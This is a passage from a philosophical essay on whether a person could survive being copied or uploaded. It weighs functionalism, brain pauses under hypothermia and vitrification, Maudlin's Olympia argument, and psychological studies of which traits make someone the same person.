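Lerchner goes further in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), arguing that computation isn't a physical process in its own right. Physical voltages vary continuously, and someone has to decide which ones count as 1s and 0s. He concludes that computation depends on a conscious "mapmaker" and so can't produce consciousness. He doesn't say that only living things are conscious, but he thinks any conscious machine would owe its consciousness to its physical make-up, not its program. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, repeat his example of a rising and falling voltage that one reader could interpret as Beethoven's Fifth and another as a list of share prices.

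Ma and Kanai accept that the labels depend on an observer, but not that everything about a computation does. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens the next gate is a fact about the circuit. A single trace fits many descriptions, but how a working machine would respond to interference rules out many of them. Whether it rules out enough is a further problem, about objects that seem to match a program by accident. Functionalists can therefore say that experience depends on this causal organisation and not on the labels.

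That seems a good answer to Lerchner, though it shows only that functionalism could still be true. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) calls the move from abstract programs to real mechanisms an advance, but objects that it still doesn't explain why any mechanism should come with experience. Metabolism has the same problem, because nobody has explained why a cell that keeps itself alive should feel anything.

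In December 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed what they call, in Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026), a third path between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. They think the brain computes, but in a way that depends on what it is made of. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* gives their two main reasons. To save energy, the brain works on several scales at once, from molecules to whole networks, and nobody can separate one scale from the rest. And because it is full of fluid, it computes with continuous quantities as well as discrete ones.

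Klatzmann and Doerig reply to arguments from continuous quantities. A digital computer rounds its numbers, and in a chaotic system a tiny rounding error soon leads to a different result. Weather is chaotic, so a forecast for a distant day will be wrong, but computers still capture how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move. A digital brain might similarly drift from the original in detail while keeping whatever matters for consciousness. The drift may still matter to a patternist, because an upload has to be a particular person, while a simulated hurricane only has to be typical.

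### How finely should a patternist describe the pattern?

A patternist can accommodate nearly all of this by including more detail in the pattern, such as how nitric oxide spreads or the timing of signals, if they matter. This is legitimate, since the word "pattern" doesn't specify how much detail to include, but each added detail leaves fewer things that could carry the pattern.

If a person is only a set of memories, beliefs and habits, any machine that reproduced them might qualify, however it worked inside. If the pattern is instead the network of causes among the neurons, a machine that looked up its answers in an enormous list would not qualify, even if every answer was right. If those causes have to be physical rather than simulated, as integrated information theory implies, ordinary computers would not qualify either. If the pattern also includes electrical fields and drifting chemicals,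 the carrier needs something for them to spread through. If it includes metabolism as well, each part has to maintain itself, and the carrier is more or less alive. A person would then be like one of Davies's thick musical works, which musicians can play only on the right instruments.

A patternist also can't add unlimited detail to the pattern. The brain's molecules keep changing, so a pattern that included every one of them would not last even a few hours. The patternist needs a level of description fine enough to include whatever produces experience, but coarse enough that the pattern lasts. If Milinkovic and Aru are right that the brain's scales can't be separated, there may be no such level.

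A patternist who decides that only flesh can carry a mind can still expect to reach Mars. Wang's view that biology contributes one unbroken process of self-maintenance would rule out the journey, because that process stops when the scanner destroys the traveller's body. The process is a pattern in Wiener's sense, and a patternist who included it in a person's pattern would agree with the animalist that the traveller never arrives.

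## Does it matter how the pattern unfolds in time?

For part of an hour, the traveller in Parfit's story exists only as a radio signal, if he exists at all, and no thinking happens in the signal. If a person is a process as well as a pattern, that gap should matter. A patternist who says it doesn't has to decide what other changes in timing a mind could survive. Perhaps a mind could also run a thousand times slower, run its steps in a different order, or never run at all.

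### A record in a cupboard

Moravec imagined people keeping copies of their minds on tape, and held that you are not dead until someone erases the last copy. On this view, a woman whose body dies the day after she makes such a tape is still not dead, even if the tape sits in a cupboard forever.

Chess players used to adjourn long games overnight, writing down the position and resuming in the morning. It would be odd to say either that the game had ceased to exist overnight or that it was still going on. If neither player ever came back, the game would be over, though nobody could say when it had ended. The woman on the tape seems to be in a similar situation. The tape keeps open the possibility of more life, but if nobody ever runs it, it is hard to see what she has gained by making it.

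### Stopping and starting a brain

Real brains can pause too, up to a point. Surgeons repairing the aorta near the heart sometimes have to stop the circulation, including blood flow to the brain. They cool the patient first to protect the brain, a procedure called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ziganshin and Elefteriades, 2013) describes the method used at Yale, where surgeons pack the patient's head in ice and cool the body to 18 or 19 °C over 30 to 40 minutes. At 18 °C, metabolism runs at 12% to 25% of its normal rate. In a series of 394 patients, the circulation stopped for 31 minutes on average and 66 minutes at most. About 5% of the patients had strokes and about 6% died.

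An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, usually goes flat as the brain cools. According to *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass*, the temperature at which this happens varies greatly between patients, and activity resumes when blood flows again and the brain warms.

Most of what these patients could do before surgery seems to come back. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (Percy, Widman and colleagues, 2009) reports on patients with mentally demanding jobs, who would be likely to notice a loss. The team sent questionnaires to 45 people who had been through the procedure, and 29 replied. It also surveyed 21 people who had had aortic surgery without it. Each patient and an informant who knew them well, usually a spouse, rated changes in the patient's memory and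 work from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much improved), with 3 meaning not much change. The patients' average was 3.01 after circulatory arrest and 3.09 without it, and the informants' averages were 3.00 and 3.03. But people who had done badly may have been less likely to reply, and a questionnaire can easily miss small losses.

CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* is better evidence because it tested patients both before and after surgery. It found some cognitive loss in 11 of 29 patients after circulatory arrest, compared with 13 of 33 who had surgery without it. Some of the losses affected memory. So the surgery often does some harm, but stopping the circulation doesn't seem to add much.

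Some patients do worse. In the studies covered by *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, 0% to 21% of patients had neurological problems afterwards, ranging from confusion to paralysis. *Neurologic Recovery after Prolonged Circulatory Arrest in Surgery for Aortic Dissection* describes a woman whose circulation stopped three times, for a total of 91 minutes. Four months later she had no general cognitive decline, but her attention was moderately impaired. None of these studies tested personality, though a husband or wife would presumably notice a drastic change.

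A flat EEG also doesn't prove that everything in the brain has stopped. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, studied 36 patients and got usable EEG recordings from nine. Three of the nine showed slow delta waves, like those seen in sleep, while their circulation was stopped. The researchers also played the names of three fruits to patients. Nobody remembered hearing them, but three patients named them when asked for the first three fruits that came to mind. The researchers treat this as a possible sign of unconscious learning, but since the fruits were apple, pear and banana, lucky guesses seem at least as likely. The delta waves are stronger evidence of brain activity, although only three patients showed them. In any case, the patients' cells went on metabolising, so these operations show that people can survive a long quiet spell in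 the brain, but not that anyone has survived a complete stop.

Researchers have brought mouse brain tissue to a complete stop. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) replaced much of the tissue's water with protective chemicals and cooled it so fast that it turned to glass instead of forming ice, which destroys connections between neurons. They used slices about a third of a millimetre thick that contained the hippocampus, and kept them for up to a week at temperatures so low that molecules no longer moved around. After rewarming, the neurons fired and sent signals to one another. In the region tested, the slices used about three quarters as much oxygen as fresh ones.

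The team also tested long-term potentiation, in which a burst of stimulation strengthens a connection between neurons for a long time. Neuroscientists widely regard this as part of how the brain forms memories. At one much-studied type of connection, the strengthening was 138% in the rewarmed slices and 158% in fresh ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

German and colleagues also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull and stored them for up to eight days. Only about one attempt in three produced tissue fit for testing. The team cut these brains into slices for its electrical tests, so it didn't revive any mice. Such slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours. The team also didn't test whether the brains had kept anything the mice had learned. If a connection can still grow stronger, the tissue can probably store new memories, but that doesn't show that it kept the old ones.

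Together, the operations and the mouse experiments are good evidence against the idea that memories exist only in continuous electrical activity. Activity can stop and start again from the structure that remains. That is encouraging for patternists, but it doesn't favour them over animalists, because the patient wakes with the same brain in the same skull, and the patient's metabolism never stopped. Reviving a whole vitrified mouse would be a harder case for anyone who, like Wang, thinks a mind needs one unbroken process of self-maintenance. But the mouse would still have its old matter in its old place. The evidence from pauses therefore doesn't show whether the pattern could start again in other matter.

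### Changing the speed and the order

Moravec gives his computerised people a control marked "speed", which lets them think a thousand times faster. Slowing down should be possible too. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, imagines a computer that takes one step every thousand years and has its parts scattered far apart for the 999 years in between. If running the right program is enough to produce a toothache, this machine will produce one over billions of years. Maudlin finds this exceedingly odd but sees no way to make an objection out of it. The toothache wouldn't feel slow to whoever had it, because their thoughts about it would be slowed by the same amount.

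Changing the order of the steps is more complicated. Suppose a computer is simulating two parts of a brain that don't affect each other for the next hundredth of a second. It can simulate either part first, and it is hard to believe that the order would matter to anyone. But it can't normally simulate Tuesday before Monday, because what happens in the brain on Tuesday depends on what happened on Monday.

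But there are sometimes shortcuts. Moravec tells the story of the young mathematician Gauss, whose teacher asked him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss noticed that they form fifty pairs that each add up to 101, so the answer is 5,050. Programmers can use similar but much more powerful tricks to rewrite a program beyond recognition. An event in the original program may then correspond only to a relation between events in distant machines at different times. Moravec thinks that if the original program simulated a person, the rewritten one does too, because "soul is in the mathematical equivalence".

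Gauss got the right answer without doing most of the additions. That is fine for a sum, where only the answer matters, but a person's experiences along the way matter too. Moravec allows the rewritten program to skip operations that make no difference in the long run. But a headache may have no effect a few days later and still matter while it lasts. If the shortcut skips the steps that the headache consists of, it may leave out the headache, even if the program ends up in the same state.

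Moravec then imagines a book containing a complete description of a person, and a superintelligent reader who works out what the person would do and feel next. The reader might skip the boring parts, or choose an ending and reason backwards to what must have led to it, as novelists do. Moravec thinks the person in the book would feel as real as anyone else. He then asks whether the reader is needed at all. If the description already implies everything the person will experience, perhaps existing as a piece of mathematics would feel the same as being simulated. He doesn't think the idea is mere sophistry, but says, "I'm not prepared to take it any further for now."

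His hesitation is understandable. If a description is enough, the woman's tape doesn't need to be run or even made, since the mathematics it records would be there anyway. Nobody could die, and a backup couldn't save anyone. Calling a person a process would add nothing to calling them a pattern. A patternist who wants to avoid these conclusions has to say what running a program adds to describing it.

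### Playing back a life

Suppose a computer simulates your brain for an afternoon and saves every state. Someone could later set it to the first state and let it compute the afternoon again, or they could display the saved states in order, like the frames of a film. The same states would occur in the same order, but in the film no frame produces the next one, so replacing the eleventh frame would not change the twelfth.

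In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, Lanier uses a disk of this kind to argue against the idea that programs have experiences. All the information about the afternoon is already on the disk, so he thinks copying the disk would do as much as having a processor read it again. A patternist can reply that a computer recalculating the afternoon does something a copying machine doesn't, because each state helps to cause the next. A recording of a pianist lacks these causal links, but it still gives listeners the sounds they wanted.

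Maudlin describes a stranger kind of replay, imagined by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Someone cuts all the connections between the neurons in a brain and attaches to each neuron a cartridge that makes it fire exactly when it would have fired if still connected. The neurons would keep firing in the old pattern even if they were scattered across the universe. If the pattern of firing is all that matters, the scattered neurons should have the same experiences as the brain. Maudlin points out that someone who thinks minds are programs can reject this conclusion, because neurons that no longer affect one another no longer run the program.

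In *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, Knight (2020) denies that a conscious state could be repeated. He argues that two instances of one state would soon develop differently because of random quantum events, and that this leads to a contradiction. But he defines a conscious state so that only one person can have it, and a patternist could reject that definition while accepting much of the physics.

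### Could a rock run a program?

If only the sequence of states matters, and not what causes what, it is very easy to find programs running in ordinary objects. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers explains the argument and tries to answer it.

Take a machine that only steps through three states, from A to B to C and back to A. Now watch a rock for six minutes. It warms up in the sun and loses a few grains of dust, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. Call its state in each minute r1, r2 and so on, and match them to the states of the machine:

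| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |
| Machine | A | B | C | A | B | C |

If "A" means "r1 or r4", "B" means "r2 or r5" and "C" means "r3 or r6", the rock has gone through exactly the states the machine would. The same method works for longer sequences, including the states a simulated brain would go through during a headache. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. Lanier makes the related point that one could in theory design a computer that reads numbers measured from a meteor shower as the program for a mind.

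We can give the machine a button that, when pressed, keeps it in its present state for the next minute. A second machine has a button that isn't connected to anything. As long as nobody presses either button, both machines go through A, B, C, A, B, C, and the rock's history matches both equally well. But the machines are different, because pressing the button in the third minute would have kept only the first machine from moving on. We can't tell from the rock's history which machine the rock is supposed to be.

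Chalmers concludes that running a program depends on what the system would do in other circumstances as well as on what it actually does. Whenever the system is in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it must go on to a state that counts as B. It must also make the right transitions for all the states and inputs that never come up. The rock fails this test because r4 might not have led to r5 if a cloud had passed over or someone had kicked the rock.

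Chalmers admits that this answer needs some repairs. A rock could pass the test for a machine without inputs if it contained something like a clock, which reliably ticks through its states whatever happens outside, and something like a dial, which stays where it is set. He replies that a machine without inputs is far too simple to describe a mind.

But even inputs aren't enough. Imagined side by side, one machine answers "0" to every number, while another checks whether the number is prime and then answers "0" either way. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, someone can label its states so that it counts as checking for primes. So Chalmers adds that the states must have parts, as a brain has neurons. Each part must occupy its own region, and what it does next must depend on the other parts in the right way. His fading-qualia argument relies on much the same functional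 organisation.

A system of this kind is very hard to fake. Every part would have to keep a record of all the others at every step, so a fake with only three parts would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in a hundred steps. Chalmers thinks that even this impossible object shouldn't count as running the program, but he isn't sure how to exclude it. He suggests requiring that the same kind of mechanism produce every step of a given kind. He also worries that his rule about regions is too strict, because ordinary computers often move data from one part of memory to another.

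That worry matters for Moravec, who imagines a mind whose parts move constantly between processors, and then one whose program has been rewritten so that every original part is spread across all the new ones. Chalmers thinks we could allow for moving data by adding a mathematical rule that relates one program to another. But if any mathematical rule will do, a rock could again count as running a mind's program. The patternist has to draw a line somewhere between moving a file and rewriting a mind beyond recognition, and it isn't clear where.

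Other critics think the answer fails for different reasons. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, points out that one system could run several programs at once and so might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this, since one computer could run two intelligent programs. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to any reliance on what would have happened. He argues that over a limited period, every ordinary object goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on a particular run. If the run is nothing more than that sequence, it is hard to see how events that never took place could give it an experience such as a headache.

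### The machine with idle parts

Maudlin had already turned this puzzle into an argument. He assumes that what someone feels at a given time depends on what is physically going on at that time. An object that does nothing, and has no effect on anything that is going on, can't make the difference between pain and no pain. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose a clockwork machine called Klara runs a program that is supposed to produce a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty.
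2. Someone records which troughs Klara fills and empties during a run, and builds a much simpler machine, Olympia. Olympia is an arm that moves along the row and fills and empties the same troughs in the same order.
3. The arm takes no notice of what is in the troughs, so it isn't running the program. People who think the toothache comes from the program have to say that the arm alone doesn't produce one.
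4. Now someone puts a float in each trough and connects it by a chain to a copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds still. If the water is ever at the wrong level, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over.
5. With these additions, Olympia would respond correctly to any other contents of the troughs. So it now runs the program, and there should be a toothache.
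6. But on this run the water is always at the expected level. The floats stay still, the chains hang slack, and none of the copies moves.
7. So machinery that does nothing would make the difference between a toothache and no toothache, which the opening assumption rules out.

The conclusion gets even stranger if the chains slowly rust while Olympia keeps repeating the same sequence. Eventually they would snap if anything pulled them, though nothing ever does. From then on, Olympia no longer runs the program, so the toothache should vanish.

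One might reply that the idle machinery changes the physical process by changing what would have happened. Maudlin answers by comparing it to pins on a pinball table. If you remove pins that the ball never goes near, the ball takes exactly the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them could change the path of a ball launched differently. That seems right, at least about the path of the ball.

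Someone could instead deny that feelings depend only on what is going on at the time. Suppose scientists record every neuron in a person's brain during two identical episodes, and a connection that neither episode used breaks in between. Anyone who holds this view would have to take seriously the idea that the person was conscious only during the first episode. Maudlin thinks nothing we know about brains supports this idea.

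In reply, *Conscious Computations* defends computational theories by arguing that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computations. The distinction is useful because the branches that a run doesn't use are part of the algorithm but not part of what the machine does. But if the unused branches don't matter, defenders of these theories need another reason to say that the arm alone has no toothache.

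The best reason is probably that the arm's movements have the wrong causes. In Klara, the contents of each trough help determine what happens next, whereas Olympia's arm would keep moving no matter what the troughs contained. Chalmers suggests a rule that each kind of step must have one kind of mechanism behind it. This rule might exclude Olympia for a similar reason, since an arm carries out the steps on the expected run and clockwork would carry them out on any other. Olympia would then have no toothache, with or without the chains. That doesn't settle the case of the broken connection, because the rest of that brain works in the ordinary way. But someone who thinks experience depends on actual causes can say the person was conscious both times.

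Maudlin's argument allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, provided its parts actually affect one another as neurons do. He argues against the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness. Patternists can accept this if their pattern is one of real causes, but then they can't count the film as conscious, and probably not the book or the most heavily rewritten programs either.

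What a person would do in other circumstances may be part of who they are, even if those circumstances never arise. Maudlin grants that intelligence and understanding seem to depend on such possibilities in a way that a toothache doesn't. He doubts that this rescues the theory, because moving an idle block would then decide whether Olympia solved a problem intelligently or stupidly. But much of someone's character seems to consist of such possibilities. We would still say that a patient whose brain is cold and silent is kind and knows Portuguese, because of what she will be able to do when she warms up.

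## Which features would a copy have to preserve?

A patient whose brain has been cold and without electrical activity may wake up still kind and still knowing Portuguese, but she won't be exactly as she was. Nobody is, even after an ordinary night's sleep, so survival can't depend on keeping exactly the same pattern.

A patternist might ask only for a pattern that is similar enough. That doesn't work either, as a small calculation shows.

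### Similarity and continuity

Suppose a person's pattern consists of 1,000 features, such as particular memories, habits and values. Each year a random 2% of them change, and none changes back. Suppose also that two stages of a life belong to the same person if at least 90% of their features match. After *n* years, the expected share of matching features is 0.98ⁿ.

| Stages compared | Features that match | Same person by the 90% rule? |
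|---|---|---|
| Year 0 and year 5 | 90.4% | Yes |
| Year 5 and year 10 | 90.4% | Yes |
| Year 0 and year 10 | 81.7% | No |

By this rule, the person in year 0 is the same person as the one in year 5, who is the same person as the one in year 10, but the people in years 0 and 10 are different. That is impossible, because identity is transitive. Similarity is not, as De Freitas and Rips (2024) point out in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, since one thing can resemble a second, and the second a third, without the first resembling the third. Lowering the threshold produces the same problem over a longer period. If 50% is enough, a girl of six is the same person as the woman of forty, who is the same person as the woman of seventy-four, but the girl and the woman of seventy-four are different people.

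Parfit's overlapping chain avoids this contradiction, because the stages in year 0 and year 10 don't have to match each other directly.

But each stage in the chain also has to be the way it is because of the stage before. If similarity alone were enough, a line of a thousand people running from you to Queen Victoria, each differing from the next in a single feature, would make you Queen Victoria.

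Such a chain still allows a person to change completely. Moravec expects people living in computers to exchange memories and skills until most of what they remember happened to somebody else. "The very concept of you will become fuzzy," Moravec writes. The chain would connect you to whoever emerged, even if that person shared nothing with you. Anyone who doubts that you would survive this thinks that some features have to stay, or at least that losing them gradually is still a loss.

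A copy would have to continue from the person as they are when the machine scans them. If it lost 20 of the 1,000 features, it would differ from the original about as much as the original will change in a year. That loss would be trivial if all 20 were memories of bus journeys, but not if they included the person's conscience and their love for their children.

### Which features matter?

Since Locke, many philosophers have given memory the main role in personal identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle from the 1950s about a man called Charlie, who loses his memories and gains accurate ones of the life of Guy Fawkes. If matching memories were enough, Charlie would now be Fawkes. A patternist can answer that Fawkes's experiences didn't cause Charlie's memories in the right way, but that doesn't tell us whether the man is still Charlie.

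A real case suggests that a person might survive the loss of his memories of events. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth describes Clive Wearing, who suffered brain damage that destroyed his memories of past events and left him unable to form new ones. Wearing repeatedly wrote in his notebook that he had just become alive for the first time, then crossed it out a few minutes later and wrote it again. He could still play the piano and make small talk. Few people would say that Wearing had died and been replaced by someone else. So either memories of events are not essential to identity, or his skills, manner and habits were enough to preserve it without them.

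Psychologists have tested which losses make people say that someone is no longer the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. Each participant read one of five endings. In one, Jim thinks and acts as before. In the other four, he can't recognise objects, has no desires, remembers nothing from before the accident, or has lost his moral conscience. Participants rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 if nothing had changed, 2.7 if he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his desires or his memories, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience.

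In a second experiment, 209 people rated how much a pill that removed a single trait would change someone, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). Moral traits averaged 61%, other personality traits 52%, desires 40%, memories 39% and perception 38%. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents was rated at 53%, compared with only 22% for memories of commuting. Losing the ability to play the piano was rated at 30%, and losing the ability to ride a bike at 20%. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones was rated at 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memory matters mainly because it connects us to other people.

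They found the same pattern with more ordinary changes. In another experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years. The participants thought that becoming cruel would change the friend's true self by 71%, and coming to hate gardening would change it by 19%.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then surveyed 248 relatives and friends, mostly spouses, of real patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. Respondents rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 4.2 for ALS, although the three groups of patients were about equally impaired in daily life. In a statistical model that compared the symptoms, moral change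 was by far the best predictor of whether the patient seemed a different person. Difficulty with language had a small effect, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

The participants were volunteers from online support groups, and each one judged both the patient's morals and identity. A wife whose husband has become cold towards her may judge him harshly on both. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that memory is the main thing that makes someone seem like the same person.

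These findings don't show that a copy with the right morals and no memories would be you. The phrase "still Jim" is ambiguous in the same way as the complaint that a friend isn't the same person since his wedding. To test this, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, repeated three versions of the Jim story and added a question that avoids the words "same" and "still". They asked how many people the story described, apart from the doctors. After excluding those who answered three or more, they had 171 participants.

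| Jim after surgery | "Still Jim" rating, Strohminger and Nichols | "Still Jim" rating, Schwenkler and colleagues | Counted one person, Schwenkler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| No memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
| No conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

People were less willing to call the patient Jim if he had lost his memories or his conscience, but they were no less likely to count one person. The difference between the two losses was small enough this time to be due to chance. In a second test, an accident turned a kind man cruel or a cruel man kind. Participants were more inclined to call him a different person if he had got worse, but 92% or 93% counted one person in either case.

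So the experiments seem to measure how much someone has changed in ways that other people care about. The counting question has a weakness too, because Jim keeps his body and part of his brain, so participants may simply have counted bodies. De Freitas and Rips describe another study in which a man called Tom received brain tissue from a dead donor. Most participants said his identity had changed if the donor's tissue replaced his whole brain, but not if it replaced 75%. People evidently think a person can be replaced, but it takes much more than a change of character.

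Jim wakes up in all of these stories, so none of them removes the capacity for experience. If a copy lacked that capacity, it wouldn't be anyone, so you wouldn't have survived. But your neighbour has the capacity too, so it isn't enough to make a copy you. A patternist therefore needs some features that make the copy conscious and others that make it you in particular.

### Where does the brain keep memories?

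Even if we knew which mental features mattered, a machine would have to copy something physical. For memories, the usual candidate is the network of synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, a review by Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but conclusive evidence is still missing. Other candidates include changes in the chemistry inside neurons, in how easily neurons fire, and in the insulation around nerve fibres. Several of these may work together or back one another up.

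*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, conducted from August to October 2024. Of these, 33 specialized in the physical traces of memory, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 70% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, rather than in molecular details.

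They agreed much less about what a copying machine would have to record. Most thought it could ignore the individual atoms in a molecule but would need to record cell structures about 500 nanometres across. There was no consensus about the scales in between, though a majority thought the machine would need the types and positions of at least some individual molecules. This can be consistent with the first answer, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptor molecules, so a map of the wiring may have to include some chemistry.

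Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention experiments on dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on neurons where many synapses form. In mature hippocampal neurons, spines disappear when the temperature drops and reappear in the same places when the tissue warms. Since people keep their memories through deep cooling, a snapshot of the spines alone might miss whatever determines where they grow back.

The survey also asked how likely it is that a brain perfectly preserved by chemical fixation and cold storage would contain enough information to recover at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Memory specialists gave a lower median than the other respondents (30% against 50%), though the difference could be due to chance. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, and some respondents called their own answers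 wild speculation. The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists disagree, but weaker evidence of how many hold each view.

### The case for the wiring

Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, is much more confident. He imagines a hospital in 2110 that preserves a woman's brain with chemicals, sets it in plastic and slices it. Electron microscopes scan the slices at a resolution of five nanometres. A computer then maps how the neurons connect, estimates the type and strength of each synapse, and runs a simulation that controls a robot body.

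Hayworth's argument that the woman survives starts by dividing the self into two parts. The "point of view" self is whatever she is experiencing at the moment. The "memory" self is everything her brain has learned, including facts, events, skills, and ways of reacting and seeing, which Hayworth thinks is mostly stored in the brain's wiring. He says people who reject uploading wrongly identify themselves with the point-of-view self. He argues that little in a moment's experience belongs to one person alone. Hayworth feeling happy is more like his friend John feeling happy than like Hayworth feeling sad. The point-of-view self also knows very little about the memory self. If someone destroyed the connections that let John understand Spanish, he wouldn't notice until he next heard it.

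This is a good argument against using a feeling of continuity to check that a copy is complete. An uploaded woman might feel entirely like herself while half her past was missing, and discover the gap only when a friend mentioned it. The argument is weaker when applied to survival, because two people's experiences can be alike without being one experience, just as two white billiard balls are still two balls. Someone who fears that her point of view will end only has to believe that it is hers, not that its contents are unique.

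Hayworth also imagines our grandchildren saying that the science of our time was unequivocal about neural circuits being the seat of the self. The neuroscientists who answered the survey fourteen years later were less certain. They gave a median probability of 40% that someone could in theory use an animal's preserved brain, plus general knowledge of how its species' neurons behave, to build a simulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells beforehand. Many respondents apparently thought that brains with similar structures could work differently in ways a structural map wouldn't reveal.

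### How close is brain emulation?

A whole brain emulation is a digital version of a brain that reproduces the brain's internal causes closely enough to behave just as the original would. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published their survey in 2025, they could cite a model of a whole fruit fly brain that other researchers had reconstructed from electron microscope images of preserved slices. The model reproduced part of the fly's feeding behaviour. That is impressive for a map of the wiring, but feeding is an instinct that flies of the same species share, so the result doesn't show that the model kept anything one particular fly had learned. A person who hopes to survive through emulation needs the copy to preserve what they have learned.

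The survey's respondents also estimated the year by which each kind of emulation would have a 50% chance of being achieved. As of autumn 2024, their median answers were about 2045 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, they gave a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. Only about one in ten thought the chance of ever emulating a human brain was below 10%.

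### A mimic is not a copy of the structure

Moravec describes a way to copy a person without scanning the brain's structure. You wear a small computer through the prime of your life. It starts with a general model of human psychology, plus your genes and some details of your life. It watches and listens, and perhaps monitors your brainwaves, until it can predict everything you do and can fool your friends on the phone. When you die, someone installs it in a mechanical body, and it "smoothly and seamlessly takes over your life and responsibilities".

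Hayworth's proposed scan would record the connections behind a memory you had never mentioned to anyone, if connections are what store it. The mimic learns about you from outside, so it can only guess at a childhood theft you never confessed or a joke you kept to yourself. Even where it gets your behaviour right, it may do so by a different process from yours. A shy man and a proud man may both stay silent at a party, and a program could predict the silence without being either shy or proud.

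Moravec could reply that a perfect mimic would have to predict what you would say in every possible situation, including under questioning about the theft. To do that, it might have to reproduce most of what goes on in your head. But then it would succeed because it had the right internal structure, and watching you lead one life for years would be a poor way to find that structure. And if a person is a process in the head and body, as Moravec holds, a copy has to do more than fool your friends.

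The mimic also shows a limit of the experiments on perceived identity. Relatives judge a patient by what he says and does. A mimic with your kindness and sense of humour might seem more like you to your relatives than an accurate emulation with a fault in its moral judgement, but their impression would not settle whether you had survived as either one.

### Is the list of features arbitrary?

Critics can object that any list of essential features reflects the interests of whoever wrote it. Philosophers tend to put memory first, while participants in Strohminger and Nichols's experiments put morality first. A pianist might insist that a copy keep her ability to play. Unless some fact makes one list correct, no fact can make it true that the copy is you.

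One reply is that most categories lack exact boundaries. No exact number of hairs makes a man bald, but some men are bald. This helps defend the 90% threshold, even though it could as well have been 89%. It doesn't help with the choice of features, because different lists give conflicting results in clear cases as well as borderline ones. If only memories of events count, Clive Wearing is gone, but if skills and manners count instead, he is not.

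A patternist could instead say that the right list of features depends on the purpose. A bank needs to know who made the deposit, while a husband wants to know whether his wife still loves him, and one list need not serve both. That seems right in these cases, but someone going under the anaesthetic in Hayworth's hospital wants to know whether she will wake up, and it is hard to see how the answer could depend on anyone's purposes.

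Hayworth accepts something close to this conclusion. He says that science supplies facts rather than values, so each of us has to decide what to count as our true self. But if deciding were enough, a man could ensure his survival by deciding that his true self was his handwriting. His decision can settle what he would be content to leave behind, but not whether he will survive.

The most practical answer is to copy everything, down to whatever scale could make a difference. A machine as good as the one Parfit imagined would preserve every feature on every list, so nobody would have to choose between the lists. Real machines will lose something, though, and their makers will have to decide which losses are acceptable. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for any confident verdict on an imperfect copy than for the claim that a person would survive perfect copying.

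### Does existing require a particular pattern at all?

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined the scattered neurons, thinks that the search for the right features is a mistake. In 1961, as a schoolboy, he came to a view much like pattern identity. He decided that an experience was like *Huckleberry Finn*, which goes on existing as long as there is a copy somewhere, so that he could outlive his body if a duplicate of him existed elsewhere in the universe. In January 1983 he found an argument that convinced him that the detailed pattern was irrelevant too. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, calls such a pattern a "detailed type". The argument runs roughly as follows:

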